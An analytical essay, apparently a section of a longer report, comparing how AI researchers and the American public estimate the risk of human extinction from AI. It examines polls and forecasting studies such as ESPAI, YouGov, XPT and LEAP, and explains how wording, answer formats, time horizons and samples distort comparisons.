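The figure for late 2024 comes from a report by Nanji for the website MarketingProfs, and those for 2025 come from YouGov (2025). The ten-point drop after 2023 is too large to be sampling error, since polls of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of around four points. Concern may have dropped because the first polls came just after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the news coverage then faded. The rise from 37% to 43% in 2025 is close to what chance alone could produce, but the next poll was higher still.

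When YouGov (2026) repeated the question in April 2026, the answers were almost identical to those from three years before, even though AI had improved enormously and far more people were using it. AI researchers' median estimates of extinction risk in ESPAI were just as steady between 2022 and 2023. Neither group's views on extinction seem to change much as AI improves.

Quinnipiac's 73% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table, so the 28-point difference between April and September doesn't show that concern rose by that much. Quinnipiac asked about AI potentially threatening human survival, which is broader than AI ending the human race. Only about 2% of its respondents gave no opinion, whereas 18% of YouGov's said they were not sure.

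Polls about extinction alone also leave out disempowerment, which ESPAI's direct questions include. The public poll that comes closest to asking about it is Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), which surveyed 1,509 American adults from 30 July to 4 August 2025. About 69% were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans, compared with 43% in a YouGov poll a month earlier who were concerned about AI ending the human race. Verasight offered three answers that expressed concern and only one that didn't, which probably explains some of the difference. But the result is at least consistent with people finding domination by AI easier to believe in than extinction.

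### How AI ranks among other threats

In the second 2023 poll, AI ranked fifth among nine threats to humanity. Of the Americans polled, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, and the same share were concerned about a world war. The share was 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change and 46% for AI. Fewer were concerned about an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) or an alien invasion (25%).

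If a quarter of the public is at least somewhat concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, people probably tell pollsters they are somewhat concerned quite readily. People were also more concerned about several specific causes than about extinction in general. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, only 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a vaguer one that includes it. The same fallacy may explain researchers' higher answers to ESPAI's loss-of-control question.

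A question that makes people choose between threats produces much lower figures for AI. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three causes that were "the most likely to cause human extinction". Their answers were:

- nuclear war, 55%
- climate change, 34%
- a pandemic, 26%
- a meteor or asteroid, 22%
- robots or AI, 16%
- a volcano or tsunami, 15%
- a religious apocalypse, 12%

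The bees dying out came next, at 11%, while an alien invasion managed only 2%.

AI again ranked fifth, barely ahead of volcanoes. Most of the 43% who had said in June that they were concerned about AI ending humanity would presumably have named something else as a likelier cause. Because respondents could choose only three causes, concern about other threats also lowers AI's share. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and a Democrat who also chose nuclear war and a pandemic had no choices left. Only 12% of Democrats chose AI, compared with 18% of Republicans.

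The public is more worried about some other harms from AI than about extinction. In the April 2026 poll, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race. On a separate question, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes (fake video and audio made with AI), 54% about the erosion of privacy and 45% about the replacement of human jobs. The public and ESPAI's researchers at least rank their fears in a fairly similar order.

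Polls outside the United States have more often asked about fear of AI in general. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the UK from 16 to 22 April 2026 and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it and only 24% thought it positive for humanity. The 41% is weak evidence of concern about extinction, because respondents may have been afraid for their jobs, which were the main subject of the study. But the poll does suggest that people outside America are wary of AI too. In YouGov's American poll earlier that month, 23% ticked "scared" on a list of feelings about advances in AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to agree with a statement that one is afraid than to pick "scared" from a list that includes milder words such as "cautious" and "skeptical".

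### Politics and age

The public has also become a less uniform group to compare researchers with. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share for the whole country has therefore probably risen above its 2023 level of 46%, unless moderates have become much less concerned.

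This split looks recent. In April 2026, YouGov found that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about AI ending the human race, a gap well within the margin of error for groups of that size. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%. The April poll is split by party and the September one by ideology, which can produce a wider gap because not all Democrats are liberals. Even so, the increase from four points to 17 suggests that opinions changed over the summer.

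Other September polls show political gaps of different sizes. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist, taken from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, as did 60% of Trump's. Both groups were equally likely to think that outcome almost certain.

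The president's dismissal of the risk may have made Republicans and Democrats disagree more, but it had not persuaded most of his voters. The partisan gap is still small by the standards of American politics. Matt Levendusky, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on a survey by its Annenberg Public Policy Center, described the relative lack of partisan division over AI as "particularly striking" when the parties disagree about almost everything else.

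Age used to divide people more sharply than politics. In the second 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By April 2026, the shares were 43% and 44%. Concern had fallen among younger adults and risen among older ones, while the national total had hardly changed. Each age group in these polls contains only a few hundred people, so the exact figures are rough, but the change in the age gap is too large to be just noise.

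The age gap remained on at least one question. When YouGov asked in August 2025 for the most likely causes of extinction, 21% of people under 30 chose AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over.

### Knowledge, use and work in technology

If knowing more about AI made people more alarmed, the best-informed members of the public should be the most alarmed and the closest to the researchers. Some polls show this pattern. In the second 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so the gap does not just reflect frequent users being more anxious in general. In late 2024, Nanji reports, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents.

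Age may explain part of this. In August 2025, 34% of adults under 30 said they understood what AI was "a great deal", compared with 5% of people aged 65 and over. If the people who say they know most about AI are mostly young, and young people were also more worried in 2023, the apparent effect of knowledge could partly be an effect of age. Rowe and Wright made the same criticism of early studies of experts. Self-reported understanding is also a poor measure of how much people know about AI.

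The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, tried to measure knowledge more directly in a survey of 2,000 American adults. It scored them on how accurately they judged what AI can already do, and people with high scores were more likely to see the risks of superhuman AI as good reasons not to develop it. But the scored items included AI's ability to deceive people and to act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who knows about those abilities has already heard some of the main reasons to worry, so the test partly measures whether people have heard the case for alarm. Field's questions about experts' familiarity with AI safety had a similar problem.

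College graduates, by contrast, seem somewhat less concerned than other people. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 43% of graduates were concerned about AI ending the human race, close to the 46% of people without a degree. But 48% of graduates were not very or not at all concerned, compared with only 32% of non-graduates, who were much more likely to be unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, 47% of graduates and 59% of non-graduates were concerned. Nearly all AI researchers are graduates, so comparing them with other graduates, who are somewhat calmer than the public as a whole, would better isolate the effect of expertise.

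Having worked in the technology industry seems to make little difference to how concerned people are about human extinction. From 18 February to 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, without naming AI. It found that 41% of all adults and 43% of those who had ever worked in the industry were concerned. People with industry experience were also more likely to be unconcerned (51%, against 45% of all adults), because fewer of them were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 46% of people with industry experience and 48% of all adults were concerned.

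People with industry experience took the idea of superhuman technology more seriously, but they were no more frightened of it. Among them, 20% said that a technology was already more intelligent than people, and another 54% thought this likely to happen eventually, compared with 19% and 46% of all adults. Sjöberg's argument that people see less danger in what they manage would fit this result. But the category "ever worked in the technology industry" covers everyone from chip designers to a phone company's sales staff. About 15% of adults in YouGov's April poll said they had worked in the industry, and very few of them can have been AI researchers.

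### An audience at Harvard

One survey did ask audience members for probabilities, using a question adapted from ESPAI. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The book was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Nate Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments as well as drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes.

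About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment by choosing one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Before the talk, the median answer was the 40% to 60% range, which Kestin and Soares treat as 50%. That is ten times the median for researchers who answered ESPAI's version of the question in 2023, and twice the median for the leading figures in AI safety who gave estimates in February 2026.

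The figure is surely this high mainly because people don't often go to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unless the subject already worries them. On another question, asked before the talk, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the same statement, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

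Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which ESPAI's respondents did not, so the Harvard median is a conditional probability. A researcher who gives 5% in ESPAI may be counting on governments to step in, and might give a higher figure if told that they won't.

The survey is more useful as evidence about familiarity. Kestin and Soares asked people how much they had heard about the arguments before that day. Apart from one person who chose "nothing at all", the answers ranged from "a little" (15 people) to "expert level" (10). Familiarity had no significant relationship with the probabilities people gave before the talk. Among people worried enough to attend, newcomers were about as pessimistic as those who had followed the debate closely.

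The talk raised estimates most among people who had heard only a little about the arguments. Of these, 60% chose a higher range afterwards, none chose a lower one, and their average estimate rose by 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered theirs, but ten people are too few to support any conclusion about experts. The overall median rose to the 60% to 80% range.

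Field had found that reading a short passage barely changed AI experts' opinions. The Harvard newcomers heard the case for an hour from one of its best-known advocates, in a room full of people who had come to hear him, so some may have felt pressure to give a higher figure. Even so, a person whose estimate can rise by 12 points in an hour probably didn't hold the first one very firmly.

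## How wording, answer scales and time horizons change the numbers

Premise 4 is that the figures for researchers and for the public measure the same thing. The best-known figures, ESPAI's 5% for researchers and Quinnipiac's 73% for the public, do not, so they don't show that the public is about fifteen times as alarmed. Few people would draw so crude a conclusion, but milder versions of the mistake are common because any two percentages look comparable side by side.

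### Why a share is not a probability

If 40 out of 100 people put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 20 put it at 2% and 40 put it at 10%, the median is 2%. The mean is (40 × 0.1 + 20 × 2 + 40 × 10) ÷ 100, or about 4.4%.

A pollster now asks the same 100 people, whose beliefs haven't changed, whether they are concerned about AI causing extinction. If everyone who puts the chance at 2% or higher says yes, the result is 60%. If only those who put it at 5% or higher say yes, the result is 40%. Another pollster asks them whether AI is likely to cause extinction. If they take "likely" to mean a chance above 50%, nobody says yes.

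Nobody can infer respondents' probability estimates from the share either. The first pollster would also have reported 60% if 60 people had thought extinction almost certain and the other 40 had thought it impossible. A share is the proportion of people whose estimates exceed some threshold, but each respondent sets their own threshold, and the pollster doesn't know it.

Many people probably call an event likely when they can easily imagine it, even if they wouldn't put its odds above 50%. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans said it was likely that AI would destroy humanity. If "likely" means more than an even chance, the median American put the odds above 50%. But when college graduates gave percentages in a 2022 survey, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. Graduates aren't typical of the public, the poll set no deadline, and the surveys were three eventful years apart,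 though these differences probably don't account for such a large gap.

Forecasting organisations can also misreport what an answer means. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In 2025 it asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been closest to a "rapid" scenario. The experts' average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The experts had predicted a share of the panel, not the probability of rapid progress, just as predicting that a candidate will get 23% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 23% chance of winning.

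### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The 2% came from a survey that accompanied the XPT, the institute's 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months debating threats to humanity (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). For comparison, the team recruited 912 college graduates online and asked them about the same threats. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

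The team then asked the same sample again in a different way. It showed people ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to state each risk as a "1 in X" chance. The median for extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction from AI, from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

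Since 2% is 1 in 50, the AI estimate fell by a factor of 600,000. In a world of about eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. A government should be willing to do almost anything about AI if it believed the higher figure, but could reasonably ignore extinction altogether if it believed the lower one.

However, the ratio between the two answers hardly changed. The AI median was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. The graduates seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other threats, but very little idea of how big any of them is.

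A few people with extreme views can't explain the fall, because the XPT team reported medians. A small subset can pull down a mean, but for the median to be this low, at least half of the graduates must have given answers of 1 in 30 million or lower. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, studied a related finding, that people judge an outcome less likely once they learn the small probability of each path leading to it. In that case, a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers did account for much of the effect.

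### The answer format and the examples

The team changed both the answer format and the examples people saw first, so nobody can tell how much of the fall each change caused.

The answer format could matter because people who have to type a percentage may favor whole numbers. In July 2018 an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism asked 395 Americans to type the percentage chance that humans would go extinct within 100 years. 20% typed 0, 12% typed 1, and only 4% typed anything in between. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may well type 1 because it feels like the smallest answer above 0.

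Some people's idea of a low percentage is much higher than that. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, recalled a podcast with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. By Karger's account, Khan said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction, and when pressed for a number, she suggested about 15%.

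The "1 in X" format lets people give a probability as small as they like, but they can misread it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against using it to compare risks, because readers may think a larger denominator means a larger risk. A graduate who made that mistake could have entered a very large X to express alarm.

The examples could matter because they suggest which answers are reasonable. Karger's team later removed the lowest examples and asked again, and several people chose the lowest of those that remained, so the list determined their number. As Karger points out, they may have been badly miscalibrated, or they may have wanted to say that the risk was very low.

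Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the interviewer to estimate the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. The interviewer guessed less than one in a million, then raised the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. The new guess was close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000.

But anyone can look up deaths from stings, whereas extinction from AI has no closely matching class of past events from which to work out a probability, as Mandel (2023) notes in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*. Whoever writes the list of examples therefore has to decide what extinction resembles. Lightning and presidential births suggest a freak event, while dice rolls and fatal car crashes would suggest a more ordinary one. A survey that used "1 in X" with only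 common events as examples would help separate the two effects, but nobody seems to have run one.

### Would the experts' answers fall as far?

ESPAI also asked for percentages and showed no examples, so its 5% could depend just as much on how the question was asked. Nobody knows whether it does, because when Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" version on experts or superforecasters.

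Critics of the tournament argue that knowing about AI doesn't stop a question's format from swaying people's answers. Even if researchers' answers fell only a thousandfold, far less than the graduates' did, an estimate of 5% would become 1 in 20,000. One of the institute's employees, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that the format would probably change the answers of the XPT's experts and superforecasters less. Most of the experts already had considered views, the employee said, and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public.

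That reply is reasonable for the XPT's experts, 44% of whom had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk. It is much weaker for ESPAI's respondents, because only about a tenth took a particular interest in the social impact of superhuman machines. Many of them were probably more like the graduates than the XPT's experts in how firmly they held their figures.

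For the inversion claim, it matters most whether the two groups' answers would fall by the same factor. If they did, the ratio between them would stay the same. But suppose the median for the XPT's AI experts stayed at 3% while the graduates' dropped to 1 in 30 million. The experts' estimate would go from 1.5 times the graduates' to 900,000 times, and the inversion would look overwhelming even though neither group had learned anything new about AI.

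Karger also described a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how best to ask about low probabilities. It asks about rare events with known frequencies, so the team can check which methods produce the most accurate answers. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some methods work better than others, but the institute does not appear to have published the results. A method that works for rare events such as lightning strikes may fail for extinction, which people can't compare with anything they have seen.

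### Multiple-choice scales

Surveys that offer a list of probabilities have a similar problem. In 2013 Randle and Eckersley asked 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries about the chance of human extinction within 100 years. The lowest option, 1 in 100, was labelled "no chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "slight possibility". About 24% of respondents put the chance at 50% or higher, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey, where people typed their own numbers. The samples differed, but the labels must have pushed some people upwards, since anyone who picked "slight possibility" was recorded as believing in a 20% chance of extinction.

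The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares could have the opposite effect. Its lowest range was "under 5%", which they labelled "very unlikely or impossible". Someone who thinks the chance is 4% and someone who thinks it is 1 in 30 million would have to give the same answer. ESPAI's median of 5% falls on the edge of that range. If AI Impacts had used the Harvard scale in 2023, it might have reported that nearly half of AI researchers considered the end of humanity "very unlikely or impossible".

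### Time horizons

Most public polls, including YouGov's question about AI ending the human race, set no deadline. Neither does ESPAI's basic question, though another version specifies "within the next 100 years". The XPT and LEAP questions cover outcomes by 2100, and Anthropic's head of alignment science gave odds of over 10% for the next decade.

The simplest way to convert between these periods is to assume the same risk every year. If the chance over T years is P, the chance over a shorter period of t years is 1 − (1 − P)^(t/T). About 74 years remain until the end of 2100, so a 5% chance by 2100 converts to a ten-year chance of 1 − 0.95^(10/74), or about 0.7%. A 5% chance within 100 years converts to a ten-year chance of about 0.5%.

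If the risk is the same every year, the Anthropic scientist's 10% within ten years implies an annual risk about twenty times that implied by the median researcher's answer to ESPAI's 100-year question, although the stated figure is only twice as large. At that annual rate, the risk by 2100 would be about 54%.

The assumption of a constant yearly risk suits asteroids, but it may not suit AI. The yearly risk from AI could be close to zero until systems are capable enough to overpower humanity, rise sharply once they are, and fall again if people learn to control them. Someone who expects such systems in the 2060s could consistently estimate a 5% risk by 2100 and almost none by 2036.

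Forecasters who gave figures for several dates provide a rough check. In the table below, the XPT figures are for extinction caused by AI. The LEAP figures are for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports on a survey from May and June 2026. The LEAP experts gave separate answers for slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

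| Experts and their median for 2100 | Earlier date | Chance if the yearly risk is constant | Median they actually gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts, 3% | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| XPT AI experts, 3% | 2050 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress, 2% | 2030 | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress, 2% | 2050 | 0.7% | 1% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress, 10% | 2030 | 0.6% | 1% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress, 10% | 2050 | 3.4% | 5% |

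The formula works fairly well for 2050 but badly for the XPT experts' answers about 2030, which were about one-fifteenth of what it predicts. In 2022 they evidently thought AI would need more than eight years to become that dangerous. If progress is rapid, the LEAP experts expect more of the risk to come early. Their medians imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% until 2050 and half that afterwards. These figures are approximate because the median answers for different dates may come from different people.

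Some people may pay little attention to a question's time limit. ESPAI's median was 5% both with a limit of 100 years and with no limit. Researchers may think that AI will end humanity within a century if it ever does, or they may have given the same rough figure to any question of this kind. Members of the public do respond to time limits, at least when one survey includes several. In a 2023 survey by the think tank Rethink Priorities, 66% said extinction from AI was "not at all likely" within ten years, and 46% said so for 50 years.

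A longer time horizon can bring sceptics' estimates closer to those of people who are worried about AI. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger described a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Asked about a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, which included AI causing the population to fall by half or more along with a large drop in wellbeing, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. The broader outcome explains some of the convergence, but Karger concluded that the groups disagreed largely about when AI would become dangerous, which a poll with no deadline could easily miss.

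### Which outcome the question describes

Quinnipiac asked whether AI could threaten human survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's question about whether it will end the human race. All 100 people in the earlier example might agree that AI could threaten human survival, including the 40 who put the chance of extinction at 0.1%.

ESPAI's median was 5% and the XPT's AI experts gave 3%, but ESPAI's direct questions also covered disempowerment, which could explain the difference on its own. We can't tell whether it does, because ESPAI respondents weren't asked to divide their estimates between extinction and disempowerment.

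Lowering the threshold from extinction to catastrophe makes a much bigger difference. LEAP's experts gave a median chance of 62% that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by then at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

The choice of outcome can also change the apparent gap between two groups. In the XPT, experts from all fields put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, the experts said 20% and the superforecasters said 9%. The experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters' for extinction but only about twice theirs for catastrophe. If researchers and the public differ in a similar way, a question about extinction could show a wider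 relative gap between them than a question about catastrophe.

### What respondents have to assume

In ESPAI's question about high-level machine intelligence, respondents had to assume that such machines would exist. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that they will ever be built, and a 10% chance that they would be extremely bad for humanity if built, should answer 10%. Asked for the chance that the machines will be built and turn out extremely bad, the same researcher should answer 5%. None of the public polls covered so far asks people to assume that the machines will exist, so none is directly comparable with the researchers' answers to this question.

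The LEAP experts' median estimate for 2100 is 2% if they assume slow AI progress and 10% if they assume rapid progress. An expert who gave those two answers, and who thought the two scenarios equally likely and the only ones possible, would say 6% if asked without any assumption. A reporter who quoted only the 10% would leave out the condition that AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

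Assumptions about policy can get lost or changed as results spread. The panel led by Saeri made its main estimates assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are. When the University of Queensland (2026) announced the results, it described this as a world where "no action is taken to reduce risk over the next 5 years". A reader could take that to mean that all existing safety work stops, which is a much more frightening assumption.

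Forecasters can also assume that a catastrophe occurs and estimate the chance that AI caused it. Mandel reports that in July 2023 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 41% chance that AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred. This figure doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is. The figures for other causes were 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for climate change or geoengineering and 3% for nanotechnology. The five add up to 109%, so at least one must be too high unless a catastrophe can have several causes at once. Somewhat different groups of people answered each question, and nobody had to keep the total at or below 100%.

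### Researchers from 2023 and the public from 2026

The most quoted researcher figures date from October 2023, and the most striking public ones from September 2026. Comparing them treats change over time as a difference between the groups. By September 2026 the public had seen three more years of AI progress than ESPAI's researchers had when they answered, along with a good deal of alarming news.

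The share of the public concerned about extinction in YouGov's polls fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, then recovered. Comparing ESPAI's 2023 results for researchers with the late 2024 poll would therefore make the public look noticeably calmer than comparing the same results with the April 2026 poll.

Other forecasts have moved faster still. Metaculus forecasters also predict when an AI catastrophe will happen if one happens this century. According to Mandel, their combined answer moved from July 2050 at the start of November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, to August 2038 in July 2023. During the XPT, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%. Karger thinks debate may have persuaded them, or the news at the time may have reassured them.

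Nobody knows whether the old figures overstate or understate researchers' current alarm. Researchers may have become more alarmed since 2023, but they may also have become less alarmed, or still say 5%. Comparing surveys from the same year avoids the problem. The nearest match for ESPAI's 2023 wave is YouGov's polling from April of that year, although ESPAI reports probabilities and YouGov reports shares of respondents. LEAP can track change more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how, in 2026, the panel again answered a question about AI's effect on society that it had first answered in the summer of 2025.

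### Which comparisons are valid

Few of the comparisons that people commonly make are between like and like:

| Comparison | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI's 5% (2023) and Quinnipiac's 73% (2026) | No | One is a probability and the other a share of people; the outcomes and years also differ |
| ESPAI's 5% and the XPT graduates' 2% | Roughly | Both are median percentages, but ESPAI includes disempowerment and its basic question has no deadline |
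| ESPAI's 5% and the graduates' 1 in 30 million | No | The answer format and the examples differ |
| The XPT AI experts' 3% and the graduates' 2% | Yes, for percentages | The outcome, deadline and answer format are the same, but "1 in X" might give a different gap |
| ESPAI's 5% and the Anthropic scientist's 10% | No | The deadlines differ, and one person is not a survey |
| ESPAI's 5% and the LEAP experts' 10% by 2100 | No | LEAP's figure assumes rapid progress and is for the death of a tenth of humanity |
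| ESPAI's 5% and the Harvard audience's 50% | No | The audience chose from ranges and had to assume little outside intervention; most were probably worried already |
| LEAP's experts and LEAP's public on one question | Yes | Both groups answer the same question in the same survey |
| YouGov's 46% (April 2023) and 45% (April 2026) | Yes, for change over time | The wording is nearly the same, though the figures are still shares |

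## Studies that put the same question to researchers and the public

A fair test of premise 3 needs both groups to answer the same question, in the same format and at about the same time. Two projects have done this for the probability of an AI disaster, the XPT in 2022 and LEAP in 2026, both run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts gave higher odds than the public in both, by one percentage point in the XPT and 27 in LEAP. But the XPT question was about the end of humanity, while the LEAP question was about an event that might kill as few as 50 people.

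### One percentage point on extinction

The XPT's organisers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. This definition is strict enough that a disaster in which AI killed 99.99% of eight billion people wouldn't count, because about 800,000 would survive.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports the medians for the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters. The graduates' figure comes from the separate online survey, where they answered in percentages.

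| Group | Number answering on extinction | Extinction from AI by 2100 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 29 | 3% | 12% |
| College graduates | 912 | 2% | – |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 2.13% |

The experts' median for extinction is one and a half times the graduates' median of 2%, but with only 29 experts, this is weak evidence that the two groups differ. Even if the 29 had been a random sample of AI experts, the median for the whole profession could plausibly have been anywhere between their ninth-lowest and ninth-highest answers. Estimates of this risk vary so much that 2% was probably within that range.

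The gap is fragile. Hadshar also gives the median tournament forecast for just the forecasters who filled in a survey after the tournament. The median for the 21 AI experts in that subset was 2%, the same as for the graduates, so leaving out eight people removed the gap.

The 29 were not a random sample either. Among the tournament's experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement hear a lot about AI risk. The briefing material may also have influenced the answers. It listed seven earlier estimates and surveys, four of which gave 5%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had been reluctant to go above the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, which the material also mentioned.

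The experts also discussed the question for months and competed for prizes, while the graduates only filled in a survey. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. People who did this best tended to give lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of the AI experts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction, about an eighth of the graduates' figure.

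That top fifth was only five people, and Hadshar warns that nobody has established whether reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy over such long periods. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. Still, the AI experts come out above the graduates, level with them or far below them, depending on which experts one counts.

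The superforecasters' 0.38% is about a fifth of the graduates' figure and an eighth of the AI experts'. Someone who counted the superforecasters as the experts would conclude that AI fits the usual pattern, with the public more worried than the experts. Karger and colleagues report that in four months of discussion, neither the AI experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views.

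Neither side's forecasting record settles who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, and both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so the experts' better record isn't a clear reason to trust their 3% more than the graduates' 2%.

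The tournament also closed a month before ChatGPT came out, and opinion outside the field became more negative soon afterwards. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected local officials in spring 2022 and another 500 or so a year later. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States between then and 2100 rose from 35% to 55%, although their answers about specific effects hardly changed. Local officials aren't the general public, and the question wasn't about extinction. But if graduates became more pessimistic in the same way, a gap of one point could easily have disappeared within a year.

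### A wider gap on a smaller disaster

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's three groups for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% for the experts, 70% for the superforecasters and 35% for the public.

This is much better evidence for premise 3 than the XPT's single percentage point, partly because the groups are larger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered an earlier LEAP survey. If turnout was roughly similar in 2026, chance can't explain a gap of 27 points.

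LEAP's public sample differs somewhat from those in ordinary polls. Most of its members had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute reweights their answers to match the US population. They have had more practice at giving probabilities than most people, which may be why they seem so much less alarmed than poll respondents. At least half of them put the chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people by 2050 at 35% or less. If their answers were consistent, they gave extinction by that date no more than the same chance. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, which set no deadline, a majority of Americans called the destruction of humanity likely.

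The LEAP question sets a low bar, though. A single airliner crash can kill several times as many people, and a very destructive hurricane can do $100 billion in damage. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Combined with the experts' 62%, that implies roughly a 31% chance by then. An engineer could believe all of this and regard AI much as other engineers regard chemical plants, as something that will occasionally kill people and needs good regulation.

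A group that gives higher odds than another for a small disaster may give lower odds for a large one. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was far below the AI experts', and their median for a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity was about a sixth of the experts'. In LEAP, superforecasters gave slightly higher odds than the experts for an event with 50 deaths. The panels and years differ, so this isn't a clean comparison.

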